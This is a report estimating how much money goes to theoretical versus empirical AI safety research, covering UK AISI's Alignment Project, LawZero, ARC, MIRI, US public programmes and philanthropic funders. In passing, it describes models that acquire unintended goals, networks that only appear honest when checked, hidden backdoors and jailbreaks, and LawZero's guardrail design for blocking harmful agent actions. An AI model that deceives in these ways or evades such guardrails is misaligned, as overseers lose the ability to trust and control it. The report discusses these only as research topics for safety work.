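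DSIT publishes only one figure a year for the institute, so the empirical share is an estimate. Half to four-fifths of the budget seems reasonable, or £30–48 million a year ($40–64 million). The top of that range leaves a fifth for policy work, administration, theory and grants, while the bottom allows for the fact that the government may pay for most of the Alignment Project from this budget. In-house theory probably has little effect on the estimate. Even ten full-time theorists at £150,000 each, including overheads, would cost £1.5 million, or 2.5% of £60 million.

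Spread over two years, the Alignment Project's funding is £13.5 million a year, equal to 22% of the institute's planned budget. Excluding the money from OpenAI and CIFAR, the institute's own contribution is at most about £10 million a year, or 17% of that budget. Subtracting the other partners' unpublished contributions would lower it further.

### How much of the money pays for theory

UK AISI's announcement gives no amounts for individual projects, so the simplest estimate uses the average of £450,000 per project. With mixed projects counted at half, the narrow count is £8.1 million in the low case and £16.9 million in the high case.

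Grants varied widely around the average, from £50,000 to £1 million. At the low end, CIFAR's $1 million supports four Canadian projects, or about £135,000 each if it covers their full cost. At the high end, the Tübingen grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years, which would cost £800,000 at £80,000 per researcher per year.

The error probably inflates the narrow count, because theorists seldom need engineers or much computing power. If theoretical projects received £300,000 on average and mixed ones £450,000, the narrow count would fall to £6.3 million in the low case and £12.4 million in the high case. Allowing for uncertainty in both how projects were sorted and how much each received, the range is £6–17 million, or 23–62% of the fund. The equivalent range for the broad count, which includes mixed projects in full and excludes empirical ones, is £9–20 million.

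The Alignment Project's range for total theory funding overlaps with the narrow count for ARIA's Safeguarded AI, which was £3.5–10 million over four years. But the Alignment Project pays for more theory each year, £3.2–8.4 million against ARIA's £0.9–2.5 million, though only for about half as long. The institute that runs the fund spends roughly four to 15 times as much each year on empirical work as the fund spends on theory.

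The table spreads the funding over two years, the longest project length the institute recommended. If the average project lasts 18 months, each annual figure rises by a third, but the money runs out sooner.

| | Pounds | Dollars at 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline sum | £27 million | $36.2 million |
| Period | two years | two years |
| Annualised sum | £13.5 million | $18.1 million |
| Narrow count, per year | £3.2–8.4 million | $4.2–11.3 million |
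| Broad count, per year | £4.5–10.1 million | $6.0–13.6 million |

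## LawZero and its Scientist AI research

LawZero is a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build an AI system with no goals of its own, and it holds one of the Alignment Project's 60 grants. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million more, nearly three times the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI. LawZero justifies its design largely with mathematical arguments, but it will probably spend most of its money on building and testing models. Whether it counts as theory therefore changes the theory total more than any earlier classification choice in this report.

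### A predictor without goals

The original proposal for Bengio's Scientist AI design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a machine that estimates probabilities and has no persistent goals that could drive plans. A user gives it some background and a statement, such as "this drug lowers blood pressure", and it returns the probability that the statement is true.

Ordinary chatbots learn first by imitating human text and then from human approval of their answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both steps can give a model goals that nobody specified. People who write text have goals, so a model that imitates them may pick up those goals. Training on approval then rewards answers for their effect on the reader rather than for being true.

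Scientist AI is meant to avoid the first problem through "contextualisation" of its training data. A chatbot trained on a web page containing the sentence "I must not be shut down" learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI's main component, the Predictor, would instead receive a record that a certain author wrote this sentence on a certain date, and would have to infer what explains it. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

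To avoid the second problem, the Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after someone uses an answer feeds back into its training. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its prior assumptions and all the data. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for bringing about some future state of the world.

The Predictor can answer a question directly or with the help of an "Explainer", a second component that proposes hidden causes or steps of an argument. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes a storm as a possible cause. The Predictor assigns a 30% chance to a storm, an 80% chance to closure if there is a storm, and a 10% chance to closure if there isn't. The overall chance of closure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. If the Predictor's direct answer is 50%, the two answers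 are inconsistent, and training is supposed to correct this.

LawZero also wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail on other AI systems, including autonomous agents. At the launch, SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) described a rule that blocks an action if its probability of causing harm exceeds a threshold. The 2026 paper uses a relative threshold, which compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. Suppose an agent tries to change a setting on a hospital network, which would raise the chance of harm from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The odds would rise about tenfold, so a guardrail that allows at most a fivefold rise would block the change. The same guardrail would allow an action that raises the chance of harm from 10% to 20%, because the odds would only slightly more than double, so operators would probably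 want an absolute limit as well.

### What the theorems cover

The mathematics of the guardrail predates LawZero. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) examines how to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. For example, three theories might put the chance of harm at 0.1%, 2% and 90%, with the data making the third very improbable. Relying on the most pessimistic theory is safe if the true theory is among the three, but it would block almost everything. The paper therefore proves bounds on how the posterior probability of the true theory compares with that of its rivals. If the true theory's probability is unlikely to be far below theirs, a guardrail can ignore the third theory and treat 2% as the upper limit on the chance of harm. The bounds fail if the system gave the true theory zero prior probability.

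The 2026 paper addresses a different risk, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that hides danger. Its main theorem sets an upper limit on the probability of this, given assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous Predictors are. The argument is that a single wrong answer rarely causes a catastrophe, so a dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training rewards that.

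The argument depends mainly on the word "coordinated". Suppose a disaster requires 20 separate understatements, each with a 10% chance. The chance of all 20 is one in a hundred billion billion if they are independent, but may be close to one in ten if a single flaw produces them all. A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so shared flaws are a serious possibility. Bengio and colleagues still give detailed reasons to expect dangerous Predictors to be very rare, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it for any actual network.

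The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures safety relative to the posterior, so even a perfectly honest Predictor could miss a hazard that barely appears in the data. ARIA's gatekeeper has a similar weakness if its world model leaves something out. A guarantee about the Predictor extends to an agent built around it only insofar as the guardrail catches what the agent does wrong.

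### What only training can test

The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualisation but does not supply an algorithm. Someone has to build software that sorts a vast amount of text into claims and facts, then test whether a model trained on the result lacks human drives. The paper also requires that nobody has selected the observations adversarially, which is hard to ensure with web data because people can plant text to influence AI systems.

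LawZero's grant from the Alignment Project pays for part of this work. According to UK AISI, the funded work includes a system that tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is. It also includes one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in natural language so that people can inspect the reasoning.

Outsiders can test some of the premises too. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier models already give consistent answers to questions like the one about the bridge, without any of LawZero's training. Earlier researchers found that language models break even simpler rules of probability, such as the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either alone. If ordinary models become consistent as they improve, one advantage of Scientist AI will shrink, although a consistent model may still have goals.

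### From $30 million to a government commitment

Bengio expected the launch money to last about 18 months, which implies spending about $20 million a year. LawZero had 15 staff at the time, so that rate would have come to $1.3 million per person a year. It probably spent less at first and planned to grow.

In August 2025, LawZero announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms, which brought the total raised to over $35 million (LawZero, 2025). *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant. The change in the total suggests the grant was about $5 million, though both totals are rounded and other donors may have contributed. At $20 million a year, $35 million would last 21 months, until about March 2027.

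Government support for LawZero began as a promise with no stated amount. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in February 2026 that the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer". LawZero was then starting a campaign to pay for more than 200 staff. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation between the two countries. Under this report's counting rules, both statements count as zero funding.

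By July LawZero had roughly 40 staff. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that its executive director, Sam Ramadori, could see it reaching 100 within a year and eventually well over 300. The commitment from Canada and Germany followed on 16 September. News reports put it at C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) described it as "up to" that amount. At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the maximum is $216 million. If that covers three to five years, which is an assumption, LawZero could receive $43–72 million a year, or two to nearly four times the launch rate.

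Much of this money will not go to research staff. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will also open a Berlin office and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Solomon defended the investment as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity". Governments with that aim might have funded a promising AI laboratory whether or not its design was based on theorems.

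### Theory, experiment or both

Plenty of engineering starts from a theory, so LawZero's reliance on theory doesn't make all of its spending theoretical. Bridge building relies on physics, for example, but isn't counted as physics research. The argument for counting all of LawZero's money as theory is that its published case for safety consists of definitions, theorems and assumptions, and that without this case there would be little reason to train a Predictor instead of another chatbot.

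Counting it all as empirical work is more plausible, because LawZero's intended product is a trained system. Patriquin describes plans to attach a guardrail to existing models, perhaps with the Canadian developer Cohere, and LawZero's vice-president suggested LawZero might one day offer an alternative to ChatGPT. Some of that would be product development, which is neither theory nor experiment. But this classification would ignore the 2026 paper, which plainly meets the definition of theoretical safety work.

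LawZero's work is best treated as a mixture of theory and empirical research, and the paper's author list gives a rough estimate of the shares. Ten of the 16 authors work at LawZero, and they made up a quarter of its staff in July 2026. Some of them probably spend much of their time on experiments, and LawZero also has computing costs that theorists add little to, so theory's share of spending could be as low as 10%. But LawZero may employ other theorists who did not work on this paper, and theory probably took a larger share when the team was small. A range of 10–40% gives $2–8 million a year at the launch rate.

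The same percentages don't apply to the government money, because LawZero can spend tens of millions of dollars on computing while the number of theorists grows slowly. If LawZero employs 10 to 25 theorists at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, theory costs $3–8 million a year, or 4–17% of the annualised commitment.

| How LawZero is classified | Theory per year, launch rate | Theory per year, government commitment |
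|---|---|---|
| All theory | $20 million | $43–72 million |
| All empirical | $0 | $0 |
| Mixture | $2–8 million | $3–8 million |

The narrow counts for ARIA's programme and the Alignment Project total $5.4–14.7 million a year. Classifying LawZero as theory would more than double that sum even at its launch rate of funding, and the government commitment would then make theory funding appear to rise sharply while the number of theorists barely changed. This report therefore treats LawZero as a mixture from here on. That also affects the durability test, because LawZero has secured its future as an organisation but passes as a theory programme only if its theorists keep their place as it grows.

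### Donors who appear in other totals

Zeff (2025), in *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab*, names four of the launch donors: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving); the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. Schmidt's support came through Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project, so its money can reach LawZero by two routes. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of the field's donors, has separate entries for Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives. Some money may appear in more than one entry, according to the survey.

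Another backer, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, manages money for other donors, so its gift may have come from someone already on the list.

If donors whose totals are already in the comparison gave between half and all of the original $30 million, then $5–20 million of LawZero's $35 million (14–57%) is new. This would add $2.9–11.4 million a year to the combined broad total. It would add $0.3–4.6 million a year to the narrow total if theory makes up the same share of every donor's money.

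The Alignment Project grant does not need to be subtracted from LawZero's $35 million total, because LawZero announced that total six months before UK AISI named the winners. The grant stays in the Alignment Project's total. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) also lists a one-year federal grant of $100,000 to Bengio for related research, but that money supports his work at Mila, the Quebec institute where LawZero began. The commitment from Canada and Germany does not overlap with the donors' totals, so all of it counts as new.

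| | Donations, 2025 | Canada and Germany, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline sum | over $35 million | up to $216 million (C$300 million) |
| Period | about 21 months | three to five years (assumed) |
| Annualised sum | $20 million | $43–72 million |
| Narrow count, per year | $2–8 million | $3–8 million |
| Broad count, per year | $20 million | $43–72 million |

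## Smaller theory groups and public programmes in formal methods

Most of the remaining theory money goes to small non-profits and US government research programmes. Five non-profits that work mainly on theory, or used to, together spend an estimated $2.6–5.9 million a year on it. The public programmes are larger, but much of their money pays for measuring AI systems or teaching computers to do mathematics, and it is debatable how much of that is safety work.

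### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit, looks for ways to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic when the event is too rare to show up in tests. ARC says it is trying to combine interpretability with formal verification.

Suppose a model produces a disastrous output once in a million uses. A tester who samples 10,000 outputs will see no disastrous ones 99% of the time. But suppose the disaster requires two internal conditions, each of which occurs once in a thousand uses. Then 10,000 samples give a rough estimate of each rate, and multiplying the two gives one in a million. This works only if the conditions are independent, so the main difficulty is finding out how the parts of a network depend on each other.

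Since 2025 ARC has concentrated on beating random sampling at such estimates, according to 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of its agenda. One intended use is adversarial training, in which developers look for a model's worst outputs and train it not to produce them. If a failure is too rare to sample, ordinary adversarial training has no examples of it to train on.

ARC's tax filing for 2024, which Siviq republishes, lists total expenses of $9.05 million, of which the theory team accounted for $1.88 million. Counting ARC's whole budget as theory funding that year would therefore overstate it almost fivefold. Another $6.64 million went to evaluations, a programme that ARC spun off in May 2024 as METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own. Of that, $4.55 million was a grant to METR. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* puts METR's own expenses for 2024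 at $8.23 million. With the grant excluded to avoid double counting, the two organisations spent about $10.3 million on evaluations, more than five times what ARC spent on theory.

Even the theory team's output is partly empirical. For 2024, ARC listed an experimental paper on rare outputs of language models alongside formal work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. ARC's theory spending comes to $1.4 million if three-quarters of the team's budget is counted, or $2.4 million if all of it is counted along with ARC's $0.53 million of management costs. ARC therefore probably spends about as much on theory each year as ARIA's whole Safeguarded AI programme, which came to $1.2–3.4 million on the narrow count.

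ARC ended 2024 with $3.3 million in net assets, enough for about 16 months of spending at the higher figure. It hired three researchers that year, so its costs have probably risen since.

### Timaeus, Simplex and Principles of Intelligence

Timaeus uses singular learning theory to study how training data and a network's design determine the network's behaviour on new inputs. In this theory, an idealised learner ends up with the solution that has the lowest score, which is roughly nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error per example and λ measures the solution's complexity.

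Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower score, at about 1,192 compared with 1,461. With 100,000 examples, the complex one does, at about 10,576 compared with 11,115. A learner could therefore switch solutions just because it had seen more data, and the new solution might be less safe in situations that training did not cover.

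The formula comes from a theorem, but only experiments can show how well it describes real networks. Timaeus has worked from the start on both the theory and "developmental interpretability", which tracks how structure forms inside a network during training. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1.557 million in January 2025 but does not give the period they cover. If the money covers one to two years and theory is a quarter to a half of the work, the narrow count is $0.2–0.8 million a year.

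Simplex also combines theory with experiment. It applies computational mechanics, a branch of physics about predicting random processes, to neural networks (Filan, 2024, *36*, a podcast interview with its founders). For example, if a source is equally likely to use a fair coin or one that always lands heads, an ideal predictor gives the always-heads coin a probability of two-thirds after one head, four-fifths after two heads, and zero after any tail. Researchers can use the theory to calculate which beliefs an ideal predictor must pass through, which can form a fractal for more complicated sources, and then look for the same pattern inside a trained network. In an early funding request, Simplex offered both existing theory and first experimental results.

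Simplex's co-founder Shai reported $30,000 in early commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By August 2025, Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, described Simplex as a grantee of the Astera Institute. Astera's job notice *Research Scientist* now lists Simplex as a team within the institute, which has an endowment of more than $3 billion. Simplex's funding is therefore fairly secure, but it is hard to measure because its costs are part of Astera's. The headcount is a guess, but five to ten staff at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1.5–3 million a year. If a third to a half of that is theory, the narrow count is $0.5–1.5 million.

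Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, pairs alignment researchers with academics who study intelligent behaviour in other fields, such as biology. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists three grants totalling $1.69 million for the fellowship. In an earlier appeal, PIBBSS put the cost of one extra fellow at about $30,000 for three months. The grants would pay for about 56 fellows at that price, so a good part of the money presumably covers staff, premises and other fixed costs.

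Some of the fellows' research is empirical interpretability work, so it seems reasonable to count a quarter to a half of the total, or $0.4–0.8 million, as theory. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, one donor says they gave partly because large safety funders were moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. Since interpretability is mostly experimental, the complaint was about neglected subjects in general and is only weak evidence that funders were avoiding theory.

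### What remains of theory at MIRI

MIRI's finances have improved greatly, but hardly any of the new money is for theory. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from MIRI's fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Good Ventures, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Someone who knew only MIRI's earlier work could easily mistake the $16.3 million total for the largest private commitment to theory in years.

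MIRI's donors were paying for a campaign against the race to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* shows that outreach spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to $3.80 million in 2025, the year its leaders published a bestselling book. Research spending fell from $3.25 million to $1.76 million over the same period.

Most of what MIRI calls research is not theory either. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax filing for 2024, describes the research programme as technical work in the service of AI governance, with publications on subjects such as how countries could verify an international agreement. But the notes to the 2025 accounts still describe MIRI as pursuing its mission through study of the "mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior". A database that classified organisations by such statements would count all $7.66 million of MIRI's spending as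 theory.

MIRI (2025) says it still supports "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research. If that means 5–25% of the research budget, the narrow count is $0.1–0.4 million a year. MIRI's theory programme therefore fails the durability test. MIRI (2024) links the cutback in alignment research to a 2021–2022 strategy review, which took place before any of the large new theory programmes existed.

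Some work in the same tradition continues elsewhere on a very small scale. *Understanding Trust project update* describes a theory project that one researcher ran in 2025 with individual funding and four mentees. Grants of this size are easy to miss, and the totals below leave them out. It would take dozens of them to change the comparison much.

### American programmes for mathematical guarantees

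The defence agency DARPA opened its AI Quantified programme (AIQ) to proposals in 2024. The programme aims to guarantee mathematically what an AI system can and cannot do. Some teams work on the mathematical foundations and others on ways to evaluate models.

Existing statistical methods can provide a limited guarantee. If a system correctly identifies 980 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, its true success rate on photographs from the same source is probably between 97% and 99%. But if the test photographs were all taken in summer, the test doesn't measure how well the system identifies photographs taken in snow. AIQ is looking for results that cover whole classes of problems, which would need a theorem about when success on one kind of problem carries over to another.

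Such a theorem would meet the definition of theoretical safety work if operators could use it to predict where a system will fail. The evaluation work is empirical. A proof that a system can do a task also does not establish that it is safe, because the system might do other things too. Counting a quarter to a half of the programme as theory is generous.

The budget is a bigger problem for the estimate. The $10–20 million a year used here is an assumption based on the usual size of DARPA programmes. It gives a narrow count of $2.5–10 million, by far the least certain entry in this section. If AIQ lasts the three to five years typical of a DARPA programme, it should still be running.

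Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), is closer to the subject. NSF launched it in 2023 with $20 million, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and announced the first awards, totalling $10.9 million, later that year. It held a second competition in 2024. Applicants had to define safety for their whole system and give rigorous evidence that the system met that definition, through either mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments.

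That rule allows theoretical work but doesn't require it. A team could qualify by proving that a robot's controller never brings it within a metre of a person, or by measuring how well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, but only the proof is theoretical safety work. If the grants from both rounds run until about 2028, the programme spends $4 million a year, of which theory gets $1–2 million if its share is a quarter to a half. If there is no further competition, the programme would fail the durability test when those grants end.

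### Whether money for AI mathematics is safety money

Two other programmes fund work on using computers to help with mathematics itself. One is Artificial Intelligence, Formal Methods, and Mathematical Reasoning (AIMing), which NSF opened in 2024 to support work on using machines to help form conjectures and write and check proofs. Its assumed cost is $2–6 million a year. The low figure corresponds to a single $6 million round spread over three years, and the high figure to a new round of that size every year.

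The AI for Math Fund is a private counterpart. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that designs and runs funds for donors, started it in December 2024 with $9.2 million from the trading firm XTX Markets. In September 2025 it announced $18 million for 29 projects, many of which will build software and datasets for machine-checked proofs. Grants last up to two years, so the fund spends about $9 million a year, and most projects should finish during 2027.

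Neither programme has AI safety as its main purpose, but both could contribute to it. Suppose a fund pays $1 million to translate 10,000 known theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Mathematicians get a library to build on. An engineer verifying the controller of a power grid may find the facts about probability she needs for her proof. An AI company can use the theorems as 10,000 computer-marked exercises to train a model to reason better in general. The funder has little control over which of these uses matters most.

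The argument for counting this as safety funding is the same as the one for ARIA's move into cybersecurity. Proofs about software have taken too much skilled labour, but if AI greatly reduced that labour, developers could verify much of the code that attackers now exploit.

However, a theorem prover only helps once somebody has written down what to prove. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is short: the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Nobody has a comparable specification for "does not manipulate its user", and improving the prover will not produce one. Easier proofs help directly when the danger comes from faulty software, but when it comes from an AI system's goals, they help only if researchers can first state the problem mathematically. That step is harder, and it is what theoretical safety work is about.

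Advances in automated proving may also harm safety by speeding up AI capabilities in general, because a proof checker gives a training process a reward that is very hard to fake. Whether this harm outweighs the benefit to verification depends on who uses the tools first, which cannot be predicted from a grant's title.

The broad count should therefore include all funding from both programmes, and the narrow count none of it. A grant from either could still qualify for the narrow count if its main product were a theorem about the safety of AI systems, but a few such grants would make little difference to the totals.

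Venture capital should be counted separately, because including it would make the comparison reflect investor interest in AI mathematics more than safety funding. Harmonic, a company that builds theorem-proving AI, raised $75 million in 2024 and $220 million in two rounds in 2025. Spread over three years, that is about $98 million a year, two to three times the broad total for all streams in this section.

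Investors receive shares and expect a profit. The company may hold their money for years, or spend it on computing, sales or products that have nothing to do with safety. A grant to a theorist earns the funder no profit, which is why theory depends on governments and donors. If Harmonic's tools make verification cheaper, safety researchers will benefit, but as customers or users of a commercial product.

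### Narrow and broad totals

In the table, "documented" means that the amount comes from accounts, a tax filing, a grant record or a funder's announcement. The share going to theory is inferred in every case. For Simplex, AIQ and AIMing, the amount is inferred too, and AIQ alone makes up more than half of the upper end of the narrow total.

| Stream | Headline sum | Period | Annualised sum | Narrow count, per year | Broad count, per year | Basis of the sum |
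|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, without evaluations | $2.4 million | 2024 | $2.4 million | $1.4–2.4 million | $2.4 million | Documented |
| Timaeus | $1.6 million | one to two years (assumed) | $0.8–1.6 million | $0.2–0.8 million | $0.8–1.6 million | Documented |
| Simplex | none published | one year | $1.5–3.0 million | $0.5–1.5 million | $1.5–3.0 million | Inferred |
| Principles of Intelligence | $1.7 million | one year (assumed) | $1.7 million | $0.4–0.8 million | $1.7 million | Documented |
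| MIRI, research only | $1.8 million | 2025 | $1.8 million | $0.1–0.4 million | $0.1–0.4 million | Documented |
| AIQ | not established | three to five years (assumed) | $10–20 million | $2.5–10.0 million | $10–20 million | Inferred |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | five years (assumed) | $4.0 million | $1.0–2.0 million | $2.0–4.0 million | Documented |
| AIMing | $6 million a round (assumed) | one to three years (assumed) | $2.0–6.0 million | $0 | $2.0–6.0 million | Inferred |
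| AI for Math Fund | $18 million | two years | $9.0 million | $0 | $9.0 million | Documented |
| Total, documented sums only | | | | $3.1–6.4 million | $16.0–19.1 million | |
| Total, all streams | | | | $6.1–17.9 million | $29.5–48.1 million | |

Part of this money will appear again among the philanthropic grants, because Open Philanthropy recommended the grants to Timaeus and Principles of Intelligence and was a partner in NSF's safety programme. If the philanthropic partners paid for half of that programme, the overlap is $1.1–2.6 million a year on the narrow count.

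## Philanthropic grants for AI safety, led by Coefficient Giving

Philanthropists committed about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and may commit more than three times as much in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of both totals. About two-fifths of the 2025 total went to technical research, nearly all of it empirical. But in July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for Resolution, a theory-focused organisation that had no committed money at its launch. That is more than the combined budgets of ARIA's Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project, though only part of it will pay for theory.

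### Yearly totals

The figures in the table come from a survey of donors posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in summer 2026. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and mostly moves their money by recommending grants. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit concerned with the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The five smaller funds are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact.

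| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Guess from its early announcements |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its planned range |
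| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Five smaller funds | $19 million | $43 million | Mixed |
| Total | $554 million | $1,793 million | |

Most of the 2026 column is guesswork. Longview's running total rose by $177 million between the end of 2025 and June 2026, and the survey doubles that rise to estimate the full year. One very large gift in the spring would make the estimate far too high. The survey gives a single yearly figure for two of the smaller funds, $13 million between them, which the table uses for both years.

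The forecast for Coefficient Giving has better support. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building. The organisation was on track for over $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August, more than in all of 2025. The survey's $400 million for 2025 covers published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, so it probably includes some policy work that the $351 million excludes.

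Some money appears in more than one row, because the larger donors also give through the smaller funds. Even if all the smaller funds' money came from donors in other rows, the 2025 total would fall by only 3%. Overlap with the government programmes is harder to estimate, because UK AISI names both Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as backers of the Alignment Project without saying how much each gave.

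More seriously, the survey covers everything donors regard as AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support liability laws and speed limits on AI development as well as research. Longview has a fund for "digital minds". Coefficient Giving is paying Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and its economic effects, $68 million over three years. It also pays for training, including a two-year grant of $23.6 million to MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers. Longterm Wiki, which copies entries from Coefficient Giving's grants database, lists that grant in *MATS Research — General Support*.

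### The part that pays for technical research

Coefficient Giving made $46 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024 and more than 200 such grants totaling $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for people who want to train as grantmakers on that team, gives a similar figure of over $150 million.

Outside estimates can miss much of the funding, as the total for 2024 shows. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from the same donor, had counted only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects that year. The $28 million estimate written in October 2024 was closer, but it came too early to include the last months of the year. Technical grants grew by a factor of 3.4 from 2024 to 2025, but comparing Transformer's 2024 figure with the funder's own 2025 figure would suggest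 that they grew thirteenfold.

Other donors rarely report research separately from their other AI safety grants. Schmidt Sciences' $10 million is all for research, and it seems reasonable to assume that a quarter to a half of the remaining $144 million is too. On that assumption, technical research received $200–240 million in new commitments from all donors in 2025.

Coefficient Giving has already described three technical grants for 2026: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute of mathematicians. If its other technical grants stay near the 2025 level, its total for the year will be about $400 million. A range of $350–500 million allows for growth or some decline in the smaller grants. Adding the other donors on the same assumptions as before, but excluding the OpenAI Foundation, gives $500–780 million.

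Researchers receive this money more slowly than donors commit it. If every grant paid out evenly over the calendar year of its award and the next, Coefficient Giving's technical grantees would have received about $100 million in 2025 rather than the $157 million committed that year. On the same assumption, researchers would receive $350–510 million from all donors together in 2026. The gap is unusually wide now because commitments are growing so fast.

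### How calls for proposals steer research

A call for proposals influences a field before the funder has chosen anyone, because researchers propose projects they expect to get funded. Open Philanthropy's 2022 round, for example, reserved the $16.6 million for projects that worked with deep learning systems, so a mathematician with a purely theoretical proposal had no reason to apply.

Good Ventures names 24 recipients of that money. Eight worked on making AI truthful and honest, seven on improving human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring and forecasting risks, and one on something else. They received about $700,000 on average, enough to pay two doctoral students for roughly four years. Those students learn experimental methods, publish experimental papers and later apply for their own grants, so one round of grants can affect what a field works on long after the money is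 spent.

Surya Ganguli, one of the interpretability recipients, now shares the Alignment Project grant for the theory of a new optimiser. His case suggests that some researchers can move between theory and experiment fairly easily, and that their safety work depends partly on what funders ask for, though he may well have wanted to do both kinds of work all along.

The next large call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), was broader. It offered roughly $40 million for 21 research areas, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourite areas and marked three with daggers to show that proposals there would face a high bar. It advised applicants who could choose between areas to avoid those three and ideally pick a starred one.

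Only one of the 21 areas was theoretical by name, the "theoretical study of inductive biases", and it had neither a star nor a dagger. An inductive bias is the tendency of a training process to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Suppose one network has learned to be honest, while another has learned to appear honest whenever somebody might check. If both give the same answers on every training example, they fit the data equally well. With a good theory of inductive biases, researchers could predict which one training is more likely to produce.

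Another area, estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to sample, had a star. It is close to ARC's work and mixes theory with experiment. The other seven stars went to empirical subjects such as jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safety training), hidden backdoors and models that only pretend to be aligned. Two of the daggers marked conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, two areas in which a theorist without an established agenda might otherwise have applied.

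This is a little surprising, because Open Philanthropy argued in the same document that most current techniques might fail on AI systems far more capable than people, and that safety at that level seemed to need a more principled theory. But it also noted that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful, and it described its list as biased towards areas its evaluators knew. That bias would tend to preserve the field's existing balance.

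The 2025 letter gives another reason for the emphasis on experiments. Early that year, Coefficient Giving had concluded that more capable models were making empirical safety work more tractable, and that the field lacked money and people more than useful research approaches. The letter says the call helped raise technical grants to $157 million, but it does not separate the call's awards from the team's other grants. The call's final cost could therefore be anywhere from the planned $40 million to well over $100 million.

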